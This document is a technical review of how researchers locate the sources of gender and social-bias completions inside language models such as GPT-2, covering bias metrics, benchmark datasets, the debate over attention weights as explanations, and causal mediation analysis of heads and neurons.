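# How biased completions arise inside language models: evidence from attention and causal interventions

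## How a language model completes a sentence and how a biased completion is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To generate text, a program uses those probabilities to pick one, appends it and runs the model again. The resulting text, called the completion, can follow social stereotypes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a much-used example from GPT-2, an English-language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gives "she" a much higher probability than "he", although the prompt doesn't specify the nurse's gender. Researchers want to know which parts of the network produce that preference.

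Social bias covers much more than pronouns, and Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *BBQ* that the field defines it in many, often conflicting, ways. Studies of model internals mostly examine only stereotyping. They usually test whether a model's probabilities follow stereotypes, which Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) define in *StereoSet* as over-generalised beliefs about a particular group of people.

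### From the prompt to the next word

Most of the models in these studies are decoder-only transformers, in which the computation at each position in the text uses only that position and earlier ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, though OpenAI has not disclosed the designs of GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the computation as a series of additions to a running total, which is enough detail to follow the nurse prompt.

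The first step cuts the prompt into tokens, the words and word fragments of the model's fixed vocabulary. "The nurse said that" makes four. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and from then on each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it twice, first through a set of attention heads and then through a feed-forward network:

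$$x_i^{\text{after}} = x_i^{\text{before}} + \sum_h \text{head}_h(i) + \text{FFN}(i)$$

Here $i$ is the position and $h$ runs over the heads in the layer. Every component takes the current sum as input and adds a vector to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

The model computes its next-word probabilities from the stream at the last position, the one for "that". The word that makes "she" probable, "nurse", is two positions earlier. A feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so only attention heads can carry information about "nurse" to the last position. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 heads that could do this, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, a more recent model from Meta, has 1,024.

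A head computes how much to take from each token separately from what to take. For the amounts, it compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to and including the current one. It then passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights, $a_{ij}$ for the share that position $i$ gives to position $j$. For the content, the head multiplies the stream at each position $j$ by a learned matrix $W_V$, which yields a value vector $v_j$. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, mapped back to the size of the stream by a second learned matrix $W_O$:

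$$\text{head}(i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

So a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and its transformed value vector. As an invented example, suppose a head at the token "that" gives a weight of 0.8 to "The" and 0.1 to "nurse", and that their value vectors, after $W_O$ transforms them, have lengths of 0.1 and 3. "The" then adds a vector of length 0.08 and "nurse" adds one of length 0.3, nearly four times as long despite its smaller weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the same pattern in BERT, an earlier transformer, where punctuation and separator tokens received large weights but contributed little. The vector's direction also matters, since a long vector may point in one unrelated to pronouns.

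The feed-forward network then multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and uses the outputs to scale a set of learned vectors, which it adds to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the outputs of the non-linear function. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) also uses the word for feed-forward units, but Vig and colleagues use it for any single coordinate of a layer's representation of a word. A finding that "a few neurons" carry a bias therefore means something different in *GKnow* than in Vig and colleagues' paper.

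After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum and this last multiplication is linear, the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" splits into direct contributions from each head, each feed-forward network and the original embedding (ignoring a rescaling step that the models apply along the way). A head also has indirect effects. For example, a head in layer 5 changes the input of everything from layer 6 upwards, and researchers have to alter the head and rerun the model to measure that effect.

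### Turning a preference into a number

Vig and colleagues measure the bias of a prompt $u$ as the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one:

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{he} \mid u)}{p(\text{she} \mid u)}$$

The bias measure is the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. A value below 1 is stereotypical, a value above 1 is anti-stereotypical, and 1 counts as unbiased. For the nurse prompt, the two probabilities are about 3.1% and 22.4%, so the ratio is 0.14. When a continuation has several tokens, the measure uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

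The ratio has an awkward scale. All stereotypical values lie between 0 and 1, while anti-stereotypical ones can grow without limit, so a few large values can dominate an average: two prompts with ratios of 1/7 and 7 are equally lopsided in opposite directions, and their mean is about 3.6. The difference of logits avoids this. Softmax divides every token's score by the same total, which cancels in a ratio, so

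$$\log y(u) = \text{logit}(\text{he}) - \text{logit}(\text{she})$$

and the same two prompts now score about −1.95 and +1.95. The logit difference also suits the study of components, since their direct contributions add up on this scale. Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, score each head by how much it favours the first token of a biased answer over the first token of an unbiased one. That keeps the calculation simple, at the price of letting one token stand for a whole answer.

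Unlike a ratio, the difference between two probabilities depends on how large they are. Probabilities of 1% and 2% have the same ratio as 20% and 40%, but the first pair differs by one percentage point and the second by twenty. Vig and colleagues address this with an alternative measure that rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, and they report that their results held whichever measure they used.

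These two-way measures don't capture changes in the rest of the vocabulary. If an intervention reduces the probabilities of both "he" and "she" to almost zero, their ratio may well be a perfect 1. Veloso and Schütze therefore report separate probabilities for the expected pronoun, the opposite pronoun and a neutral token such as "they", along with the gap between the masculine and feminine outputs.

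Chat models seldom answer with only a pronoun, and researchers usually give longer answers to a second language model, the judge, to label. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) ask models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They instruct the judge to label an answer fair if it refuses to choose and unfair if it chooses a group. One sample answer says that research shows women are more likely to take on caregiving roles, and the judge labels it unfair because it chooses a group. The label therefore shows whether an answer chooses a group, regardless of whether the answer is accurate. Islam and colleagues instead have a judge grade the strength of the stereotype from 0 to 3. They checked the judge on 400 pairs of answers that it had graded differently, and where human annotators had a clear preference, the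 judge agreed with them 88% of the time.

Agreement with human annotators does not establish what a label measures. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows this with a rule-based version of the fair/unfair label. The rule matched human annotation on 87% of 120 answers, but it can return "unfair" only when it finds the name of a group in the answer. In a set of 60 one-sentence answers, the label matched the presence of a group word in 59, so any component whose activity correlates with one also correlates with the other.

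Parrish and colleagues point out that a difference in likelihood need not change the answer a model gives. If the probability of "she" falls from 22% to 12% while that of "he" rises from 3% to 10%, a program that always picks the most likely token still prints "she".

### Minimal pairs, and two kinds of gender

The ratio for a single prompt is hard to interpret, because a model might favour "she" after almost any prompt. Researchers therefore run the same model on minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in the word under study, such as "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". Any difference in the output then comes from the changed word.

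The choice of replacement word matters because it can mix two kinds of gender. In English, "woman" is female by definition, so a "she" that follows it reflects factual gender. "Nurse" has no gender in its meaning, so a "she" that follows it reflects stereotypical gender, a social association that varies with time and place. Veloso and Schütze build their benchmark around this contrast, with prompts such as "The woman is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't", where "she" is correct English after the first but a guess after the second. Changing "nurse" to "man" replaces a stereotypically gendered word with a factually gendered one, so a component that responds to the change might carry the stereotype, the dictionary meaning, or both.

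### The test sets

Six collections of prompts recur in this research. Vig and colleagues made the Professions set by putting 169 occupations into 17 sentence templates, which gives 2,873 prompts like the nurse example. The set includes crowdsourced ratings of how strongly each occupation is gendered by definition ("actress") or by stereotype ("nurse").

WinoBias and Winogender began as tests of coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (2018), Zhao, Wang and colleagues wrote the WinoBias sentences about people identified by occupation. They found that three existing systems resolved pronouns more accurately when the correct person fit the gender stereotype for the occupation. Rudinger and colleagues introduced Winogender in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), using pairs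 of sentences that differ only in the gender of the pronoun. Vig and colleagues turned both sets into sentence completions. For example, after "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer.

StereoSet covers gender, profession, race and religion. Its items offer a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one. According to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), the unrelated continuation takes account of the model's general language ability, so that a model that cannot tell sense from nonsense is not mistaken for an unbiased one.

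Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write the 1,508 sentence pairs in *CrowS-Pairs*, which cover nine types of bias. The sentences in each pair differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, for example, a surprising discovery comes from a "female astrophysicist" in one sentence and a "male astrophysicist" in the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence, and the ideal is 50%. BERT scored 60.5%. The comparison uses only the probabilities of the words the two sentences share, because a common name like "John" would otherwise make its sentence more probable simply by being frequent. The test was designed for models that fill in blanks, but *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that it also works with models that predict the next word.

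BBQ, from Parrish and colleagues, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old attend a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. Without further information, the right answer is "unknown". A second version of the context adds facts that make one of the two people the right answer. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), the original scoring combines accuracy on each version with two bias scores from −100 to +100. Some recent work, including *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), reports only the two accuracies. Several of these datasets have been criticized, in some cases by the makers of another. Nangia and colleagues, who made CrowS-Pairs, recruited annotators who judged 62% of a StereoSet sample valid, compared with 80% for CrowS-Pairs.

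### Three questions about where a bias comes from

The source of a bias can mean the words in the prompt that triggered it, the parts of the network that carried it, or the training that produced it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats these as three attribution problems that separate research communities have pursued with similar techniques.

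A researcher can find which words lead the model to predict "she" by deleting a token and measuring how far the probability of "she" falls. With a minimal pair, the researcher already knows much of the answer because they chose which word to change.

The training question takes the most computation to answer. The most direct test is to remove a text from the training data, train the model again and compare the results. Repeating this for every text used to train a large model is impractical, so researchers have developed approximations. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts the model in two opposite directions and looks for the training samples whose loss differs most between the resulting versions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that any single family of such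 methods may give an incomplete view. Vig and colleagues provide cruder evidence by comparing GPT-2 small with a copy that has random weights. On the Professions set, replacing the occupation with a word like "man" or "woman" raised the ratio in GPT-2 small by an average of 112 times its original value, but by only 0.12 times in the copy. Training evidently creates the effect, but the comparison cannot identify which texts are responsible.

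Most of the evidence on biased completions from inside language models concerns the second question, about components. Answering it doesn't necessarily answer the third. Even if an attention head carries information from "nurse" to "that" in every run, we can't tell from its weights which training sentences the model learned the association from.

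## Reading attention weights

A model computes its attention weights on every run, so plotting them takes little extra computation and can help an analyst look for the components that move information about "nurse" to the end of a prompt. The analyst runs a sentence through the model, collects the weights from each head and draws a line from each token to the earlier tokens it attends to, with thicker lines for larger weights. To study gender, the analyst replaces "she" with "he", runs the sentence again and compares the two plots.

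### The doctor and the nurse

In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) introduced a tool that draws these plots and tried it on GPT-2 small. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the model generated "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about.'" With "He" in place of "She", it generated "asked her if she ever had a heart attack." Vig interprets these continuations as implying that "She" is the nurse and "He" is the doctor, although the prompt doesn't specify either. In one attention head, whose pattern looked like coreference resolution, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor".

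This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one head and two sentences. Vig picked the head because of how its pattern looked and didn't test whether the continuations would change without it. The pronoun is also already in the prompt here, whereas in "The nurse said that" the model has to supply it. So the plot shows which occupation a head links to a given pronoun, but not why a model would choose one pronoun over the other.

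Vig seems to have grown more careful. The first paper, from April 2019, says the plot suggests that perceived gender heavily influences the model. The second, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019), came out two months later and repeats the example without that sentence. It adds that attention may have limited value for explaining individual predictions, and cites a paper that had just started a debate about this.

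### Does a weight explain a prediction?

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace tested both conditions on models much simpler than GPT-2. In these models, a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, a single attention layer averages those vectors, and an output layer makes the prediction. The tasks included question answering and classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries.

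For the first test, they also measured each word's importance by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the word's input changes, and by deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the averages rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

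For the second test, Jain and Wallace froze everything except the attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held a large share. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 in classification, and often found some. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few telling words decide those cases, and moving attention away from those words did change the output.

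Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. In classifiers that sort documents into five or ten classes, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the class but removing a random one did not in about 8% to 12% of documents. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed it, perhaps because several sentences carried the same signal. They also removed items one after another, following either a gradient ranking or the attention ranking, until the class changed. For every model in which an encoder first mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

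Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had constructed those weights separately for each text, without using the parameters that normally compute attention, so no actual model produced them. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words and the output is a single number, so one would expect some other weighting to give the same number.

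Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own, on binary classifiers:

- They forced the model to weight all words equally. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01, so they dropped both: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes data it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a good deal, which makes the alternative weights found there less impressive.
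- They gave the trained model's weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes data it scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal ones.
- They trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked, with no real loss of accuracy. But when they gave such weights to the simpler network, it usually did badly, scoring 0.700 on film reviews against 0.905 with the original weights.

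So the trained weights do contain information about which words matter, but a model can reach the same predictions with quite different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, meaning one that describes how the model actually arrived at its output. Research on bias needs a faithful explanation, since the question is whether attention to "nurse" makes "she" more likely. Their reply offers little assurance that attention provides one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should use attention at all, when saliency methods, such as those based on gradients, are designed to produce them. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still describes the debate as unlikely to end soon.

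Most of these experiments used classifiers with a single final attention layer, and their results don't carry over directly to models that generate text. Serrano and Smith point out that almost anything might change the next word in language modelling, so a changed decision is too coarse a signal. GPT-2 small also has 144 attention heads instead of one attention layer, and the residual stream carries information past all of them. For such a model, the arithmetic of a single head gives a more direct reason to be cautious about reading attention weights.

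### What a weight leaves out

Suppose a head reads the prompt "The doctor told the nurse that" and, at "that", attends only to "doctor" and "nurse". Suppose also that the value vectors have two coordinates after $W_O$ transforms them. The first is the direct effect on logit(he) − logit(she), so a negative number favours "she". The second covers everything unrelated to pronouns.

| Token | Weight | Transformed value vector | Weighted vector | Length of weighted vector |
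|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.75 | (0.4, 3.0) | (0.30, 2.25) | 2.27 |
| "nurse" | 0.25 | (−2.0, 0.5) | (−0.50, 0.125) | 0.52 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | (−0.20, 2.375) | 2.38 |

This head has a direct effect of −0.20, which lowers the ratio of "he" to "she" by about 18%. It gives "doctor" three times the weight of "nurse", but the vector for "doctor" contains little about pronouns. A reader who saw only a plot of the weights, with a thick line to "doctor" and a thin one to "nurse", would probably guess that the head favours "he".

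If the first coordinate of "nurse" were +2.0 instead of −2.0 and the attention weights stayed the same, the head's effect would be 0.30 + 0.50 = +0.80, which more than doubles the ratio of "he" to "she". The plot would be identical in both cases because it doesn't show the value vectors. Vig listed adding them to the tool as future work.

A large weight can also be a default, because a head has to distribute all its weight even when no token is relevant. Vig noticed that many heads in GPT-2 put all their weight on the first token, and suggested that this happens when the pattern a head responds to is absent from the text. In "The nurse said that", a thick line from "that" to "The" may therefore mean only that the head's pattern is absent.

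The vector at a position can also contain information from other words. After the first layer, the vector at "said" can already include information that a head copied from "nurse". A later head that attends to "said" may then pick up the association with women, even though a plot of its attention shows no line to "nurse". The classifier experiments support this. In Jain and Wallace's models, attention agreed much better with gradients when each word's vector came from that word alone. Serrano and Smith found that without an encoder to mix the words, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Transformers mix information between positions in every layer, so in later layers a weight on a position is least likely to be a weight on the word there.

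### Weighing attention by vector length

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a partial repair, which they call norm-based analysis. Instead of the weight $a_{ij}$, it uses the length of the vector that the head actually adds for each token:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert$$

This measure leaves out the constant terms that some models add. Researchers applied it to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. For the separator token, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads tended to give the token larger weights where its vector was shorter. This supports the idea that attention to such a token can be a way of doing nothing.

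Common words gave a similar result. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. Common words evidently have less influence in BERT because their vectors are shorter, which a plot of attention weights would not show. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths of the weighted vectors also matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights alone.

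Norm-based analysis corrects for short vectors, and therefore for most idle attention, but it doesn't account for direction. In the table above, the vector from "doctor" is more than four times as long as the other, so the method would rank "doctor" first, just as the plot does. It also doesn't separate out information that has already moved between positions. To find out whether a head favours "she", an analyst needs the first coordinate, which is the part of the vector that bears on the pronouns. Even that leaves out whatever later layers do with the head's output.

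### Why a head attends where it does

None of this explains why "She" attends to "nurse". The explanation has to come from the query vector at "She" and the key vector at "nurse", which Vig's tool can display coordinate by coordinate. Vig used it to examine a GPT-2 head that attends less to more distant words. The query vectors were nearly the same for every word except the first, which suggests that the content of the text hardly affects this head's attention. A few of the 64 coordinates seemed to account for most of the decrease with distance.

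*AttentionViz* (2023) extends the approach from single sentences to collections of texts by placing queries and keys on a shared map, where an analyst can look for patterns.

Either tool could help explain the doctor-and-nurse head. If the query at "She" matched "nurse" on the same coordinates as "mother" and "woman", that would be evidence that the head attends to "nurse" because of a gender association. If the query matched any recently mentioned person, the plot would need another explanation. Vig's two papers don't examine the head this way.

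### Bias detectors built on attention

*Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2024) goes beyond single plots with ATLAS, a method that uses attention to locate bias automatically. ATLAS is designed for questions that force a choice between two people, such as whether a grandson or a grandfather trying to book a cab was not comfortable using the phone. The bias ratio $b$ is the probability of the likelier answer divided by that of the other, so a ratio of 1 means both answers are equally likely.

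ATLAS averages the attention from the prompt's last token to the likelier answer across all heads in each layer, and selects the three layers where this average is highest. It then scales down that attention in those layers, trying different factors for each prompt to bring $b$ as close to 1 as possible. The overall score is the average of $\exp(1 - b)$ over prompts, where $\exp(1 - b)$ is 1 for no preference and about 0.37 when one answer is twice as likely as the other. Changing attention weights in this way is an intervention, and causal mediation analysis treats such changes more systematically.

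Adiga and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on BBQ and on adapted versions of CrowS-Pairs and Winogender. The selected layers were mostly around the last third of the model. Scores rose on every dataset, by an average of 0.313 for GPT-J, 0.190 for GPT-2 XL, 0.173 for LLaMA 2 and 0.127 for LLaMA 3. These average 0.20, but the paper's abstract gives the improvement as 0.28.

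An increase in the score means little by itself, because the method searches for the scaling factor that improves the ratio and then computes the score from that same ratio. The comparison between layers is better evidence. In GPT-J, the same search reduced the bias ratio more in the three selected layers than in three random, middle or bottom-ranked ones, for every BBQ category. Attention to the likelier answer in the selected layers therefore seems to help produce the preference.

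It is unclear whether those layers contain a bias. The ratio counts any preference as bias, including one for the anti-stereotypical answer. A model also has to get its answer from somewhere in the prompt, so the same layers might well stand out for a question that involves no stereotype, such as who arrived first. The paper reports no such comparison. Adiga and colleagues also tried selecting layers by the difference in attention to the two people, which they found more intuitive, but this reduced the ratio less. The method they kept doesn't compare attention to the two people, which fits the suspicion that it finds the layers that retrieve the answer.

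Split words are also a problem. If the tokenizer cuts "grandfather" into "grand" and "father", ATLAS selects its layers using only the weight on "grand". In a decoder-only model, the vector at "grand" cannot depend on the later token "father", so it cannot distinguish a grandfather from a grandson.

After the scaling, GPT-J switched to the other answer in 26% to 83% of prompts, depending on the category. The new answer, for example that the grandson was uncomfortable with the phone, still has no evidence to support it. ATLAS doesn't offer BBQ's "unknown" option.

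*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention probing, which trains a classifier on attention, as one baseline for detecting biased BBQ answers. The paper's own detector groups features of the model's activations into "parcels" (270 in Gemma2-2B) and feeds 12 summary numbers to a simple classifier. The baselines learn from the same labelled answers. Either kind of detector can succeed by finding anything inside the model that differs between answers labelled fair and answers labelled biased, whether or not it helped produce them.

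Even a very strong correlation can suggest the wrong explanation. Alam first concluded that a bias score for attention heads tracked the length of the model's responses. The correlation was −0.950 and held up in every further correlational check Alam could construct, but the first intervention ruled that explanation out.

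## Causal mediation: changing one component at a time

Only an intervention, which means changing something inside the model and measuring what happens to the output, showed that Alam's explanation was wrong. Vig and colleagues brought a systematic way of doing this to the study of gender bias by applying causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to GPT-2. They concluded that the effects of gender bias are sparse (a few components produce most of them), synergistic (neurons do more together than separately) and decomposable (direct and indirect effects add up to the total). An earlier conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), covered only sparsity. Sparsity is also the best-supported finding, because the other two depend heavily on how the paper measures an effect.

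Researchers had forced individual neurons on or off before this work. But in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) credit it with popularising causal methods and encouraging others to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and attention heads.

### The drug and the aspirin

The method goes back to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. Pearl imagines a drug that gives patients a headache, for which they tend to take aspirin. The aspirin may have its own effect on the disease. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is called the mediator.

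The total effect is the difference in outcome between taking the drug and not taking it, with patients free to take aspirin. The natural direct effect is the change in outcome when patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the change when they go without the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. A manufacturer who could remove the headache would want to know the direct effect, because it shows whether the drug would still work.

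Doctors cannot measure these last two effects in a single patient. They would have to treat an untreated patient to find out how much aspirin that patient would take if treated, and the patient would then no longer be untreated. Statisticians can estimate the average effects over many patients, but only under assumptions that are often hard to check.

This problem doesn't arise with a language model, because a researcher can run the same prompt any number of times, save what a component computed in one run, and insert it into another. Vig and colleagues could therefore calculate each effect directly for each prompt, as if they had tested every combination of drug and aspirin on the same patient.

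### The three effects for the nurse prompt

Here the prompt is the patient, changing "nurse" to "man" is the drug, and a component $z$ of the model is the aspirin. The outcome is the bias ratio $y$ of "he" to "she". Write $z(\text{nurse})$ for the value that the component takes when the prompt contains "nurse". The three effects are then

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

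$$\text{NDE} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\,z(\text{nurse})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z(\text{man})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

and the paper averages each of them over all prompts. Pearl uses plain differences. Vig and colleagues divide by the original ratio because $y$ varies so much from prompt to prompt.

The ratio after "The nurse said that" is 0.14. After "The man said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so the ratio is 13.1. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6 (93.8 without the intermediate rounding).

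Measuring the indirect effect takes three runs. The researcher first runs the nurse prompt and records the ratio, then runs the man prompt and saves the component's value. In the third run, the researcher uses the nurse prompt again but replaces the component's value with the saved one, and the model recomputes everything downstream of the component. The table shows the real numbers for the prompt alongside invented numbers for one component.

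| Word in the prompt | Prompt that sets the component | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.14 | |
| man | man | 13.1 | total: 92.6 |
| man | nurse | 8.73 (invented) | direct: 61.4 |
| nurse | man | 0.21 (invented) | indirect: 0.5 |

A large total effect doesn't by itself show a stereotype. If a model associated nurses equally with "he" and "she", its ratio would start at 1, and changing "nurse" to "man" would still raise it to 13.1, for a total effect of 12.1. That part of the effect comes from the model's association of "man" with "he".

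Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect more generally as the change in any measure of the output when a researcher sets the mediator to another value. That value can come from another prompt, as here, or be an average or zero. Activation patching and ablation are both versions of this intervention.

### What the two tests change

To test neurons, Vig and colleagues used the Professions prompts, replacing stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output at the profession word, with the word embedding counted as layer 0. The researchers checked the templates by inserting "man" and "woman" directly. With "man", "he" was 3 to 55 times as likely as "she", depending on the template.

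For attention, the researchers used the WinoBias and Winogender prompts. In the example with the nurse and the farmer, the bias ratio is the probability of "was screaming" (the farmer) divided by that of "was caring" (the nurse). The intervention changes "she" to "he". To measure a head's indirect effect, the researchers keep "she" in the prompt but give the head the attention weights it would have had with "he", leaving the value vectors unchanged. This directly addresses the doubts about attention plots, because the test changes the weights that a plot shows and measures whether the continuation changes too.

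### Total effects

| Model | Parameters (millions) | WinoBias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distil | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The results on WinoBias and Winogender mostly fit this conclusion, although the increase levels off. On the Professions prompts, only XL has a clearly larger effect than the smallest model (distil, a compressed GPT-2), and the other three models have smaller effects than distil.

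The comparison with random weights is clear-cut on the Professions prompts, but on Winogender the trained model's effect is only twice the random model's. The WinoBias and Winogender figures also come from filtered prompts. For each model, the researchers dropped every prompt with a negative total effect and then the lowest quarter of the positive ones, which left 87 of 160 WinoBias prompts for GPT-2 small. Almost any model will have a positive average after this filtering, which probably explains part of the random model's effects of 0.07 on WinoBias and 0.05 on Winogender. Without the filter, the effect in GPT-2 small falls from 0.25 to 0.12 on WinoBias and from 0.10 to 0.02 on Winogender.

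Some evidence suggests that the Professions effects track stereotypes. The logarithm of the total effect correlates with crowdsourced ratings of how gendered each profession is, at 0.35 to 0.45 depending on the model. On the coreference sets, its correlation with employment statistics is only 0.17 to 0.26.

The paper also reports that effects are much larger for female professions (129 in GPT-2 small) than for male ones (15), and suggests that society sees women's professions more narrowly. But these figures don't fit the paper's overall average of 112. After leaving out words like "actress", the paper lists 26 professions with a female stereotype and 122 with a male one, which would give an average of about 35. Switching the labels gives about 109, and also brings the other four models to within about 1% of their reported averages. Perhaps "female" refers to the word "woman", which replaced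 the male professions. If so, the larger effects belong to stereotypically male professions like "doctor".

Vig and colleagues also tried a gender-neutral version, in which they changed the profession to "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects were smaller and more consistent, between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four models up to GPT-2 large. The researchers could not separate the singular "they" from the plural, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", where "they" may mean people in general.

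### A few heads and a few neurons

In GPT-2 small, a few heads had much larger indirect effects on WinoBias than the rest, and most of these were in the middle layers. To find how many heads produce the full effect, the researchers built up a group, adding at each step the head that raised the joint effect most. Changing ten of the 144 heads had the same effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads added came from layers 4 and 5. The random model showed no such pattern. Across four sizes of GPT-2, matching the full effect required 6% to 8% of heads on WinoBias and 4% to 5% on Winogender.

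Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, while others increase it. These contributions roughly cancel out, so the ten heads alone can reach the level of the full set.

The three strongest heads attend to different words. On the nurse-and-farmer example, head 10 in layer 5 (5-10) attends from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype. Head 5-8 attends to the words just after that person, and head 4-6 attends to the other person. Vig had picked out head 5-10 by eye a year earlier in the doctor-and-nurse plot. The intervention shows that this head's weights affect the continuation, which the plot could not show. Whether head 4-6 makes the other reading more or less likely depends on its value vectors.

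The neuron results show a different pattern, with the strongest effects in the word embedding and the first layer and a small bump in the middle of the network. Vig and colleagues added neurons 96 at a time, in order of their individual effects, and found that 4% of them (about 400 of roughly 10,000) matched the full effect in GPT-2 small. Of those neurons, 57% were in the embedding and the first layer.

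Part of this pattern follows from the design. "Nurse" and "man" are one token each, so replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" turns the prompt into "The man said that". Changing the embedding layer must therefore be able to produce the full effect. The model doesn't use the last layer's output at "nurse" to predict the word after "that", so changing that output must have no effect. Somewhere between these layers, attention heads copy the information to the end of the prompt, and after that a change at "nurse" is too late to affect the prediction. The decline from early to late layers would therefore appear for almost any property of the word. The design doesn't guarantee, however, that so few coordinates are enough.

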